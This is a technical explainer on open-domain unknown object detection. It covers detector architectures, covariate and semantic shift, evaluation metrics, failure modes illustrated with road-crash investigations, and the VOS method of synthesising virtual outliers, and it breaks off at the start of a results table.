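# Detecting unknown objects in unseen domains without auxiliary data

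## Detectors, two kinds of shift, and how errors are counted

An object detector takes an image and returns rectangular boxes around the objects it finds, each with a category label such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its makers choose the categories in advance and train it on images in which annotators have drawn boxes around objects of those categories. Objects in these categories are called known objects, and all others are called unknown objects. Many papers use the terms in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) instead.

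A detector trained on street photographs from sunny afternoons will eventually run at night, in fog or with a different lens, and its images will include objects outside its list of classes. In *Percept, Memory, and Imagine* (2025), Wu and Deng named this combined problem open-domain unknown object detection (ODU-OD). The task is to detect unknown objects in a kind of imagery absent from training, using no data beyond the labelled training set.

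### From image to boxes

For example, a car's front camera might take a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high. It shows a parked car, a pedestrian and a deer at the roadside. The detector's list contains "car" and "pedestrian" but not "deer".

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages, and much of the research on unknown objects still starts from this design. A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a feature map, a grid of roughly 60 by 40 cells, each holding a list of numbers that describe its part of the image. The detector places nine reference boxes, called anchors, on every cell, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 20,000 anchors in total. A small network then gives each anchor an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains an object of any kind, and shifts and stretches the anchor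 to fit.

Many of the resulting boxes overlap almost completely, so the detector removes near-duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With an IoU limit of 0.7, about 2,000 proposals remain, and the best 300 or so go on to the second stage.

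Faster R-CNN's objectness score covers an unannotated class such as deer only by luck, because of how training labels the anchors. An anchor counts as "object" if its IoU with some annotated box exceeds 0.7, or if it is the best match for that box. It counts as "not object" if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Training ignores the remaining anchors. If a training photograph contained an unlabelled deer, the anchors around it would normally count as "not object". Ren and colleagues state that their score measures membership in a set of object classes versus background.

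The second stage comes from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). The network pools the part of the feature map inside each proposal's box into a small grid of fixed size, say 7 by 7, and further layers compress the grid into one feature vector. Methods that synthesise unknown objects mostly work on such vectors rather than on pixels. The network uses the vector to compute a raw score for each of the K known categories and one for "background". A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) turns the K + 1 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A parallel output gives four numbers per category that refine the box.

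There is no slot for "unknown". Whatever probability the deer's region carries has to go to the known categories or to background.

Finally, the detector discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold and runs non-maximum suppression again, this time separately for each category. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors usually produce around 1,000 raw predictions, and that engineers usually set the confidence threshold where accuracy on known categories peaks. The final output includes the car and the pedestrian with their boxes, while the deer is either labeled as a known category or missing.

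*Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes a query-based detector, in which each object query is a learned vector that ends up describing one candidate object. Each of the 300 queries predicts a reference point in the image and gathers features from 128 positions around it (four points for each of eight attention heads on each of four feature maps), whereas the older DETR detector attended to every position. The queries also exchange information with one another. Training pairs each annotated object with exactly one query and pushes the unpaired queries towards "no object", so duplicates rarely arise and the design needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. The detector produces one vector per query, just as Faster R-CNN produces one per region. It also treats unlabelled objects as Faster R-CNN does, since a query that settles on an unlabelled deer has no annotated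 box to pair with and is pushed towards "no object".

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define both shifts for image classification. Write X for the image and C for its category. Under covariate shift the images change while the relation between image and category stays put:

P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X), but P_test(C | X) = P_train(C | X).

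Under semantic shift the relation changes while the images do not:

P_test(C | X) ≠ P_train(C | X), but P_test(X) = P_train(X).

The semantic case is an idealisation, because a photograph of a new kind of animal also differs from the training photographs in other ways. Wang and colleagues note that the two shifts occur together in common tests, such as when a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs has to flag pictures from Places, a collection of scenes.

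Detectors predict boxes as well as categories. In *Domain Generalisation for Object Detection*, Seemakurthy, Bosilj and colleagues (2022) describe a domain D, meaning one kind of imagery, by the joint distribution P_D(I, C, B) of images I, categories C and boxes B. It factors into P_D(I), how the images look, and P_D(C, B | I), which objects and boxes go with a given image. A pure covariate shift would alter only P_D(I). Many earlier studies assume this kind of shift, but Seemakurthy and colleagues reject the assumption. They have a point, because a faint grey smudge that is probably not a car on a clear road may well be one in fog. In practice, the term "covariate shift" is used more loosely to mean that the images look different but the categories keep their meaning.

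*Decompose and Attribute* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic shift in detection more cleanly, using sets. Training covers a set of categories C_s. The target domain contains a larger set C_t, and the unknown categories are those in C_t but not in C_s. Yuan and colleagues also count as unknown the unlabelled objects already present in the training images, like the deer above.

Suppose, then, that the source domain is clear-day street photographs with labelled cars and no labelled deer, and that the unseen domain is fog.

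| | Source domain: clear day | Unseen domain: fog |
|---|---|---|
| Known object: car | No shift. Label it "car". | Covariate shift. Still label it "car". |
| Unknown object: deer | Semantic shift. Do not give it a known label. | Both shifts. Do not give it a known label, although everything else looks unfamiliar too. |

The hard cases are at the top right and bottom left. A foggy car and a clear deer both differ from the training data, but the detector should accept the car and reject the deer. A detector that flags whatever looks unfamiliar will reject foggy cars, and one trained to ignore unfamiliar appearance may accept the deer. Wang and colleagues describe the same tension in classifiers between staying robust to covariate shift and detecting it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ODOV*, criticize existing studies for typically treating the two shifts as independent problems, although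 they often occur together and interact in real scenes.

### What "without auxiliary data" forbids

"Without auxiliary data" means that training uses only labelled images from the source domain. This excludes pictures of real unknown objects, which a method called Outlier Exposure uses to train a classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the categories when given an outlier. It also excludes images from the target domain, even unlabelled ones. This second restriction distinguishes domain generalisation from domain adaptation. Seemakurthy and colleagues explain that adaptation adjusts a trained model with unlabelled target images, whereas in generalisation the parameters must be fixed before any target image is available. Their version of generalisation uses several labelled domains for training, while ODU-OD normally uses just one.

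Methods may still use anything computed from the source images. They can perturb colours or textures to imitate other weather, or use the feature vectors of known objects to build virtual unknown features, which are synthetic vectors that stand in for unknown objects. In practice, the rule also allows pretrained initial weights. Yuan and colleagues, for example, restrict themselves to a labelled source domain but start from a network pretrained on other images.

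### The datasets and the tasks

Seven datasets recur in the experiments:

- PASCAL VOC: everyday photographs with 20 labelled categories; the 2007 edition has about 5,000 images for training and validation and 5,000 for testing.
- BDD100K (Berkeley DeepDrive): varied driving scenes.
- COCO: everyday photographs with 80 categories, of which 20 match those of VOC and 60 do not.
- OpenImages: a large photograph collection with many more categories, down to single items of cutlery.
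- Cityscapes: urban street scenes from a car's viewpoint.
- Foggy Cityscapes: the Cityscapes scenes with artificial fog.
- Clipart1K: clip-art drawings of the VOC categories.

Four tasks use them in different ways. The set-ups are easy to compare because Wu and Deng test one method on all four in *World Feature Simulation*, the supplement to their paper.

| Task | Trains on | Tests on | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
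| OOD object detection | VOC or BDD100K | Test images of the training dataset, plus COCO and OpenImages pictures chosen to contain no known category | FPR95, AUROC |
| Open-set object detection | The 20 VOC categories | Images with those categories and the 60 other COCO categories | Wilderness impact, AOSE; elsewhere also unknown recall |
| Single-domain generalised detection | Sunny daytime driving | The same categories on clear nights, in rain by day and by night, and in daytime fog | mAP |
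| ODU-OD | VOC or BDD100K | The OOD object detection test images, re-rendered in three artistic styles | FPR95, AUROC |

OOD object detection and open-set object detection are easy to confuse. In OOD object detection, the detector produces its boxes as usual, and a second score then sorts those boxes into known and unknown. The detector is not required to put a box around the deer. In open-set object detection, the detector has an extra label, "unknown", and should put a box with that label around the deer. Wu and Deng's tests of ODU-OD use the looser OOD requirement. Their unseen domains are the styles "acrylic", "purple brush" and "sketch", so the fog and darkness of the driving example appear only in the single-domain task, where every scored category is known.

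Yuan and colleagues combine both shifts with the stricter requirement that the detector find unknown objects. They train on Cityscapes and test on Foggy Cityscapes or BDD100K, or train on VOC and test on Clipart1K. They withhold some categories from training and measure how many objects from those categories the detector finds. *ASGS* (2025) calls this related task single-domain generalisable open-set object detection.

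### How errors are counted

The standard measure for known objects is mean average precision (mAP). An evaluator ranks all boxes labelled "car" by confidence and counts a box as correct if it overlaps an annotated car enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. A second box on the same car counts as an error. Further down the list, recall (the share of annotated cars found so far) rises, while precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) tends to fall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r, AP = ∫ p(r) dr from 0 to 1, and mAP is its mean over the known categories. For example, Ren and colleagues reached 69.9% on VOC 2007 when training on that dataset alone. Unknown objects affect mAP only when a detector mistakes one for a known category, which adds an incorrect box.

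FPR95 and AUROC evaluate the second score, which is used to label finished boxes "known" or "unknown". This score might be the largest softmax probability, or the energy score, which is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores and is low for inputs that the classifier recognises strongly. The threshold on this score is separate from the confidence threshold, which has already determined which boxes exist. Known is the positive class, so a false positive is a box from the unknown-object images that is labelled known.

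Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes on the known-object test images and 400 on the unknown-object images. FPR95 uses the threshold at which 95% of the known detections, here 950, pass. If 320 of the 400 unknown detections also pass, FPR95 is 320/400, or 80%. Lower is better, and an uninformative score would give an FPR95 of about 95%.

AUROC does not depend on a fixed threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of known detections accepted against the share of unknown detections accepted, as the threshold varies over its whole range. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known detection scores as more "known" than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC and FPR95 can disagree about which score is better. In tests by Montoya and colleagues on COCO images, using a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, the largest softmax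 probability gave an AUROC of 80.0% and an FPR95 of 77.7%. The energy score ranked random pairs less reliably, with an AUROC of 72.4%, but let fewer unknowns through at the threshold FPR95 uses, with an FPR95 of 64.4%.

Both measures count boxes regardless of their contents, so they omit objects that never received a box. The open-set measures start from annotated objects instead. A detector can find an unknown object and label it unknown (a true positive, TP), find it but give it a known label (misclassified, M), or put no adequate box on it (dismissed, D). Absolute open-set error (AOSE) is the number of misclassified unknown objects, M, and unknown recall is TP / (TP + M + D). Unknown precision is the share of boxes labelled "unknown" that sit on an annotated unknown object.

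Continuing the example, suppose the unknown-object images contain 1,000 annotated unknown objects, each with at most one box. Of the 320 boxes accepted as known, 240 are on these objects and 80 are on background or something unannotated. Of the 80 boxes flagged as unknown, 60 are on annotated unknown objects. AOSE is then 240, unknown precision is 60/80, or 75%, and unknown recall is 60/1,000, or 6%. The remaining 700 objects have no box, and FPR95 would still be 80% even if 7,000 objects had no box.

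AOSE grows with the number of unknown objects in a test set, so it is useful only for comparing methods on the same images. Montoya and colleagues therefore divide it by the number of annotated unknown objects, which gives 24% here, and call the result the normalised open-set error. They describe another measure, wilderness impact, as the proportion of AOSE among all the known detections. It needs test data containing both known and unknown objects, so they leave it out of their benchmark, where the unknown-object images contain no known objects.

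## How a detector fails when appearance and categories both change

Take the roadside photograph again, this time in fog, and a detector that learned "car" and "pedestrian" from clear-day images. It can make four errors:

- It labels the deer "car" or "pedestrian".
- It puts no box on the deer.
- It misses the parked car.
- It finds the car but rejects it as unknown.

These errors have different causes, but an adjustment that reduces one of them often increases another.

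### The deer: mislabelled or ignored

The detector can label the deer a "car" because of how it computes class probabilities. Its last layer multiplies the region's feature vector h by each category's weight vector w_k to get a raw score z_k = w_k · h (leaving out a constant). The softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, however little the region resembles anything in the training data. If "pedestrian" and "background" both get low probabilities, "car" has to get a high one.

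Training adjusts the weights until the right category wins on the training vectors, and it does little to control the scores far away from them. Suppose some region has raw scores of 2 for "car", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "background". Now stretch its feature vector without changing its direction:

| Length of the vector | Raw scores | Probability of "car" | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | −2.4 |
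| Doubled | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | −4.1 |
| Tripled | 6, 3, 0 | 95.0% | −6.1 |

As a feature vector grows longer in the "car" direction, it moves further from the training data while the probability of "car" approaches 100%. The energy score falls, which also indicates stronger recognition, so switching from softmax to energy doesn't remove the problem. An unknown object such as a deer won't necessarily produce such a vector, and many unknown objects get weak scores, which is why these scores are useful. But training only on known objects doesn't rule out such vectors for unknown objects.

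Some detectors, including Deformable DETR, score each category separately with a sigmoid (a function that maps a raw score to a value between 0 and 1). Their probabilities need not add up to 1, so a deer could in principle score low in every category. But the raw scores can still grow without limit in the same way.

Detectors ignore a deer largely because they learn from the training labels to treat unlabelled objects as background. Faster R-CNN can lose the deer at three points. Its proposal may have too low an objectness score to rank among the top 300, the second stage may assign most of the probability to "background", or the score for its best known category may fall below the final confidence threshold. A score that sorts the final boxes into known and unknown can't recover the deer, because it has no box.

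If the training categories included "horse", the deer's resemblance to a horse would make the detector more likely to draw a box around it, but also more likely to mislabel that box as "horse".

### The car: missed or rejected

Fog lowers contrast and softens edges, so a foggy car produces different features from a clear one. Yuan and colleagues plotted network features from Cityscapes, Foggy Cityscapes and BDD100K, and the coarse part of the features formed clearly separate clusters for the three datasets. The detector still uses the weights and thresholds from clear-day training. If the car's objectness or class score drops far enough, the detector discards the car at the same three points as the deer. Dense fog can also hide a car so completely that no threshold would recover it.

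A detector needs an additional rule to reject objects as unknown, such as "accept a box only if its energy score is below −4". Without auxiliary data, developers can only set this cut-off on source-domain images. The detector may then correctly locate a car in fog and score "car" as its most likely category, but give the box an energy score of −3, so the rule wrongly rejects the car as unknown.

### Why moving the threshold doesn't solve it

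The obvious response is to loosen the cut-off. In an invented example, a recognition score, where higher means "more known", follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 for each kind of object. The mean score is 10 for clear-day cars, 7 for foggy cars and 5 for clear-day deer.

| Minimum score for acceptance | Clear-day cars accepted | Foggy cars accepted | Clear-day deer accepted as known |
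|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 95% | 56% | 20% |
| 3.7 | 99.9% | 95% | 74% |

The stricter cut-off accepts 95% of clear-day cars but rejects almost half of the foggy ones. The looser cut-off accepts the foggy cars, but it also accepts about three quarters of the deer.

If fog also lowered the deer's mean score by 3, a cut-off of 3.7 for foggy images would restore the original balance, accepting 95% of foggy cars and 20% of foggy deer. But developers would need foggy images to find that cut-off, and the rules of ODU-OD forbid using them. The system would also need a way to detect when to apply it. If the system used 3.7 in all weather, it would accept more deer on clear days.

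Lowering the confidence threshold involves a similar trade-off, since the detector recovers faint cars but also draws more boxes on deer. If it has no "unknown" label, it mislabels every additional deer it finds. A low absolute open-set error (AOSE) can therefore mean that a detector missed most of the unknown objects.

### Deformable DETR without a remedy

Yuan and colleagues ran a plain Deformable DETR as a baseline for their method, which shows how a detector performs when nothing is done to handle unknown objects or new domains. The source domain was Cityscapes for the two street datasets and VOC for Clipart1K. For the foggy images, they chose the withheld categories in four ways: those unlike the known ones in meaning (the "heterogeneous" split), those similar to them, rare ones and frequent ones.

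| Test images | Withheld categories | Known-class mAP | AOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | 3, unlike the known ones | 37.69 | 454 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 3, similar to the known ones | 39.59 | 4,283 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 3, rare | 52.01 | 1,055 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 3, frequent | 30.68 | 2,719 |
| BDD100K | 3, unlike the known ones | 13.24 | 956 |
| Clipart1K | 6 | 18.34 | 4,567 |
| Clipart1K | 8 | 18.17 | 5,379 |
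| Clipart1K | 10 | 16.39 | 6,402 |

Unknown recall is zero in every row. This is true by construction, since a detector without an "unknown" label can't label anything unknown.

With the same heterogeneous split, known-class mAP is 37.69 on Foggy Cityscapes and 13.24 on BDD100K, which suggests that good performance in fog is a poor predictor of performance in other unseen domains. Foggy Cityscapes keeps the original scenes and camera and adds only artificial fog, whereas BDD100K also has different streets. Yuan and colleagues point to BDD100K's low light, motion blur and small objects.

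The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the detector lost outside Cityscapes, because neither figure comes from clear Cityscapes images. mAP also doesn't distinguish a missed car from one with a badly placed box or the wrong label. It depends heavily on which categories count as known, ranging from 30.68 to 52.01 on foggy images alone.

AOSE also needs careful interpretation. On Clipart1K it rises 40%, from 4,567 with six withheld categories to 6,402 with ten. But the number of withheld categories rises 67%, so AOSE per category falls from about 760 to 640. The detector makes more of these errors because it faces more unknown objects, and there is no evidence in these figures that it handles each one worse.

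The ninefold gap between similar and dissimilar categories in fog, 4,283 against 454, is expected if the detector tends to give unknown objects the labels of known objects they resemble. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two splits withhold different categories, which may contain different numbers of objects. The gap between rare and frequent categories suggests that frequency alone matters a good deal.

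One of the four errors, rejecting a car in fog as unknown, does not appear in these results because plain Deformable DETR has no rule for rejecting anything.

### What happens when a classifier can reject

*On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains* (Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues, 2021), a robotics study, measured this error directly in image classification. It tested classifiers that assign an image to a known category or reject it as unknown, and that learn new categories over time. These classifiers don't have to locate objects, so they can't miss one as a detector can.

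Fontanel and colleagues used three collections covering the same 51 categories of household objects. ROD shows each object on a table, with no clutter and no changes in lighting. synROD contains computer-rendered versions. ARID shows the objects at different sizes, with varied backgrounds and lighting, and sometimes partly hidden. Twenty-six categories were known and 25 unknown. The classifiers started with 11 known categories and learned the other known categories five at a time, and the scores were averaged over these steps.

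All three classifiers, called NNO, DeepNNO and B-DOC, compare an image's feature vector with the average vector of each known category. DeepNNO, for example, computes for each category y

score_y = exp(−½ ‖z − μ_y‖),

where z is the image's feature vector and μ_y the category's average. It picks the category with the highest score, unless none exceeds a threshold, in which case it rejects the image. An unknown object should lie far from every average. Unfortunately, so may a familiar mug in poor light.

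The classifiers trained on ROD labelled about 65% of the known objects correctly in ROD images when they had to choose a known category, but only about 20% in ARID images, where the surroundings were new. When they could also reject objects as unknown, their accuracy on the known objects in ARID fell to barely 7%. The rejection rule therefore discarded about 13 of every 20 known objects that the classifiers would otherwise have labelled correctly in ARID.

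Training on synROD produced a similar pattern. DeepNNO scored 47.6% on synROD itself without rejection, but with rejection it scored only 9.6% on ROD and 5.4% on ARID. NNO, the oldest and simplest of the three methods, did considerably better on known objects. Fontanel and colleagues attribute this to its low threshold, which led it to reject fewer images. They suspect that B-DOC's performance suffered because it learns a separate threshold for each category from reserved training images, which do not represent the new domain.

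This is good evidence that a looser threshold keeps more of the known objects in a new domain, which is one half of the trade-off. It's less informative about the other half, because the study's overall score doesn't show how many additional unknown objects NNO let through. That score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known objects and accuracy in the open-set test, so it is low whenever either is low.

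Would it help to add a technique for coping with new domains? Fontanel and colleagues tried three that need only one source domain:

- RSDA searches for combinations of changes in colour, contrast, brightness and cropping that the current classifier handles worst, and trains on them.
- RR adds a side task, in which the network has to work out how far an image has been rotated relative to the original.
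- SC hides the features that contributed most to a correct answer, so that the classifier has to learn to use others.

They did help, in some cases with large relative gains. When the detectors were trained on synROD and tested on ARID, SC doubled DeepNNO's overall score and quadrupled B-DOC's. When NNO was trained on ROD and tested on ARID, RR and RSDA each more than tripled its score. But the starting scores were very low. Even with RR, NNO on ARID remained 40 points behind plain NNO on ROD, and the best versions of DeepNNO and B-DOC remained almost 30 points behind. The study's abstract describes the problem as only slightly mitigated, which is a fair description of the remaining gap but not of the relative gains.

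The exact numbers probably don't apply to object detectors, since the classifiers also had the difficult task of continually learning new categories. But the same mechanism applies to any detector that rejects objects because their features are far from, or only weakly resemble, those of the source domain. Training a network to handle new domains doesn't by itself set the rejection threshold correctly.

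### Three road-safety investigations

These errors matter most when a machine acts on the detector's output. But there is little suitable evidence from accidents, and the official investigations below mostly concern objects from known categories.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the event in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system could label an object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicyclist" or "other", where "other" meant unknown. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB lists what followed:

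| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
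| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's previous positions when predicting its path. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. These two rules kept it from detecting that the woman was walking into the car's lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms. The human operator was looking down and had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the circumstances of the crash.

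The Uber crash in Tempe is a poor example of a missed unknown object. The woman who was hit belonged to a known category, "pedestrian", and the system tracked her until the crash. There is also little reason to blame an unseen domain, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company allowed testing at night. Most of the labels the system gave her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, rather than from a camera.

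The case shows that an "unknown" label is not enough. The system repeatedly labeled the object "unknown," but the rest of the software treated the object as if it wouldn't move. A detector with perfect unknown recall would have made this car no safer unless the planning software handled unknown objects more cautiously.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars, with the BlueCruise driver-assistance system steering and controlling their speed, hit stationary cars at night at over 70 mph. Three people died. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system did not detect a threat. The software that combines camera and radar data detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence that the car was a threat was too low to trigger a request for emergency braking. It requested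 a driver warning in the last 0.2 seconds, because a warning requires less certainty than braking.

Ford also designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous too. In this real-world case of the threshold problem, Ford accepted more missed cars in exchange for fewer false alarms. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*), which is compatible with the system having worked as designed.

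Cars are a very familiar category, so the crashes aren't direct evidence of how detectors handle unknown objects. They are closer to cases of a known object being missed in difficult conditions, although the NTSB didn't establish whether darkness, speed or the limits of radar mattered most. It judged that the combination was probably more than Ford's collision-avoidance systems could handle. It also found that both Ford drivers were distracted, and that the Philadelphia driver was speeding and impaired by alcohol.

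The official case closest to covariate shift is an open investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA states that in one of them the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation has since moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers nine incidents and an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

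The suspected fault is that the software did not detect that its view had degraded, and so did not warn the driver. Noticing such a shift is a different task from recognising a car in fog or flagging a deer. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reported in July that the analysis could lead to a recall.

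## Sampling virtual unknowns from Gaussian models of known classes

A detector trained only on known objects has no examples of what to reject, and the rules of ODU-OD forbid collecting real ones. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed Virtual Outlier Synthesis (*VOS*), which makes substitutes from the known objects. It estimates where the feature vectors of each known category lie, creates new vectors at the edge of each group, and trains the detector to tell these from real known objects. It works with feature vectors because generating convincing images is much harder.

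### From known features to virtual unknowns

VOS uses the vector h that Faster R-CNN computes for a region just before its class scores. In Du and colleagues' detectors this vector has 1,024 entries. Each training step has three parts:

1. VOS adds the vectors of the labelled objects in the current images to a queue for their category, and drops the oldest ones. Each queue holds 1,000 vectors for VOC and 300 for BDD100K, where some categories have few objects.
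2. It computes the average vector μ_k of each category k, and a single covariance matrix S, which describes how vectors spread around their own category's average.
3. For each category, it draws 10,000 random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k and covariance S. It keeps the least likely one as a virtual unknown and throws away the other 9,999.

If N_k is the number of queued vectors in category k, N is the total number, and y_i is the category of object i, the estimates are

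μ_k = (1/N_k) Σ h_i, summed over the objects in category k,

S = (1/N) Σ (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, summed over all objects.

The density of a drawn vector v, with m entries, is

p(v) = (2π)^(−m/2) |S|^(−1/2) exp(−d²/2), where d² = (v − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ_k).

The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far v lies from the average in units of the spread in each direction. The least likely draw is the one with the largest d.

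Sharing one covariance matrix assumes that every category's distribution has the same shape and differs only in location. VOS could hardly avoid this strong assumption, because the 1,000 vectors of one category can't determine an invertible 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, and d² would be undefined without one. Even the pooled estimate is rough for BDD100K, where 524,800 distinct numbers are estimated from 3,000 vectors. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, a reimplementation that takes parts of Du and colleagues' code, adds 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of the matrix to keep it invertible. Like the original, it keeps one vector from 10,000 by default.

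### An example with two categories

Suppose feature vectors had only two entries. The average vector is (0, 0) for "car" and (4, 0) for "pedestrian", and the covariance is the identity matrix, so d is ordinary distance. In two dimensions, the share of a category's vectors with a squared distance above c is e^(−c/2), so the outermost 1% lies beyond a squared distance of 9.21, or a distance of about 3.03 from the average. The sampling rule in this example keeps only draws from that outermost 1%.

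| Object | Position | Squared distance from "car" | Squared distance from "pedestrian" | Could a virtual unknown fall here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer on a clear day | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | No |
| Car in fog | (0, 3.5) | 12.25 | 28.25 | Yes |

The deer is an unknown object, but it lies halfway between the two categories, and 13.5% of each category's own vectors are farther out, so neither Gaussian can supply a virtual unknown near it. Fog has moved the car so far out that only 0.2% of clear-day cars lie as far, so VOS may place a virtual unknown at its position even though cars are a known class.

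VOS also doesn't compare a draw with the other categories. A draw for "car" at (3.5, 0) has a squared distance of 12.25 and would pass, although it lies in the middle of the pedestrians.

The example illustrates only the sampling rule. The boundary a trained detector learns also depends on the score and the loss described below.

### What changes with 1,024 entries

In two dimensions, a typical draw lies about 1.2 from the average, and the least likely of 10,000 lies about 4.3 away, more than three times as far. With 1,024 entries, d² for a Gaussian is the sum of 1,024 squared standard normal variables, which has an average of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45. So a typical draw lies 32.0 from the average, and the least likely of 10,000 lies about 34.7 away, only about 8% farther.

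The known vectors form a thin shell around an almost empty centre, and the virtual unknowns form another shell just outside it. Two ordinary draws lie about 45 apart, and a virtual unknown lies about 47 from an ordinary draw. The density is about 10³⁹ times lower at the virtual unknown than at the typical draw, which misleadingly suggests a much bigger difference.

The larger number of dimensions makes a virtual unknown for "car" very unlikely to land among the pedestrians, because draws point in random directions. But it doesn't help with the foggy car. Suppose the 1,024 entries are uncorrelated and fog shifts each of them by 0.42 of its standard deviation. No single entry would look unusual, but the car would typically lie 34.7 from the class average, as far out as the virtual unknowns.

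These distances assume that known vectors are Gaussian. In common versions of Faster R-CNN, the last step before the class scores sets negative entries to zero, so known vectors have none, but a Gaussian sample can contain them. A detector may therefore learn to separate virtual unknowns from known objects by artifacts of VOS's sampling, such as negative entries, which do not help it detect a real unknown object like a deer.

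### The energy score and the training loss

VOS has to turn each vector into a number that training can push up or down, and it uses the energy score for this. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced this use of energy in image classification. If f_k is the raw score of category k and f_max the largest of these scores, then

E = −log Σ_k exp(f_k), and log(largest softmax probability) = E + f_max.

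For a familiar image, E tends to be low and f_max high, so adding them cancels part of the signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, gave a softmax probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph from SVHN, a set of house numbers. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

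They also argue that energy follows the density of the training data, so that rare inputs get high energy. This is only loosely true. Adding the same amount to all of an image's raw scores changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities, so ordinary classification training doesn't determine the energy. VOS adds a loss that does depend on energy.

Du and colleagues use a weighted version,

E(h) = −log Σ_k w_k exp(f_k(h)),

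where k runs over the known categories and training learns the weights w_k. The learned weights tracked the number of training objects in each category, which varies widely in driving data. A small network φ, with 512 hidden units, takes the energy and returns another number, which gives the probability that the object is known:

p_known(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E(h)))).

The extra loss is the usual one for a two-way choice. If the angle brackets stand for averages,

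L_uncertainty = ⟨−log p_known(h)⟩ over known objects + ⟨−log(1 − p_known(v))⟩ over virtual unknowns.

If φ gives −2 for a real car, p_known is 0.88 and the car adds only 0.13 to the loss. If φ gives −1 for a virtual unknown, p_known is 0.73 and the loss is 1.31, so training mostly adjusts φ's output for the virtual unknown. The VOS paper first presents a simpler loss that counts vectors on the wrong side of zero energy. It prints that loss with the signs reversed, but the logistic version is correct.

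Training minimises the detector's ordinary category and box losses plus β times this loss, with β = 0.1. The extra loss starts only after two thirds of training (iteration 12,000 of 18,000 for VOC), because early on the network doesn't separate the categories well enough for the Gaussians to be meaningful.

VOS uses virtual unknowns only during training. At test time, it accepts a box as known if p_known reaches a threshold γ, which users usually set so that 95% of known detections from the source domain pass. A car in fog can therefore be rejected as unknown because its score falls below a threshold set on clear-day images.

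The trained boundary can't simply be the circles of the two-category example. The raw scores are linear in the feature vector, and the energy is minus the logarithm of a sum of their exponentials, which makes it concave. The energy at (0, 0) is therefore always at least the average of the energies at (0, 3.5) and (0, −3.5), which both qualify as virtual unknowns for "car". If φ rises with energy, no weights in the last layer can put both points above a cut-off while keeping the average car, at (0, 0), below it. The mathematics therefore doesn't support the common picture of a tight boundary around each known category, though VOS can still learn something useful because φ needn't rise steadily and real feature vectors aren't exactly Gaussian.

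### The results of 2022

Du and colleagues tested VOS on OOD object detection, using Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 network. They checked the unknown-object images by hand for known categories, but later checks found errors in these image sets. They compared VOS only with methods that, like VOS, train without real unknown objects. The table shows FPR95, with the standard deviation over three runs for VOS.

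| Training data | Unknown-object images | Plain energy score | Best rival | VOS |
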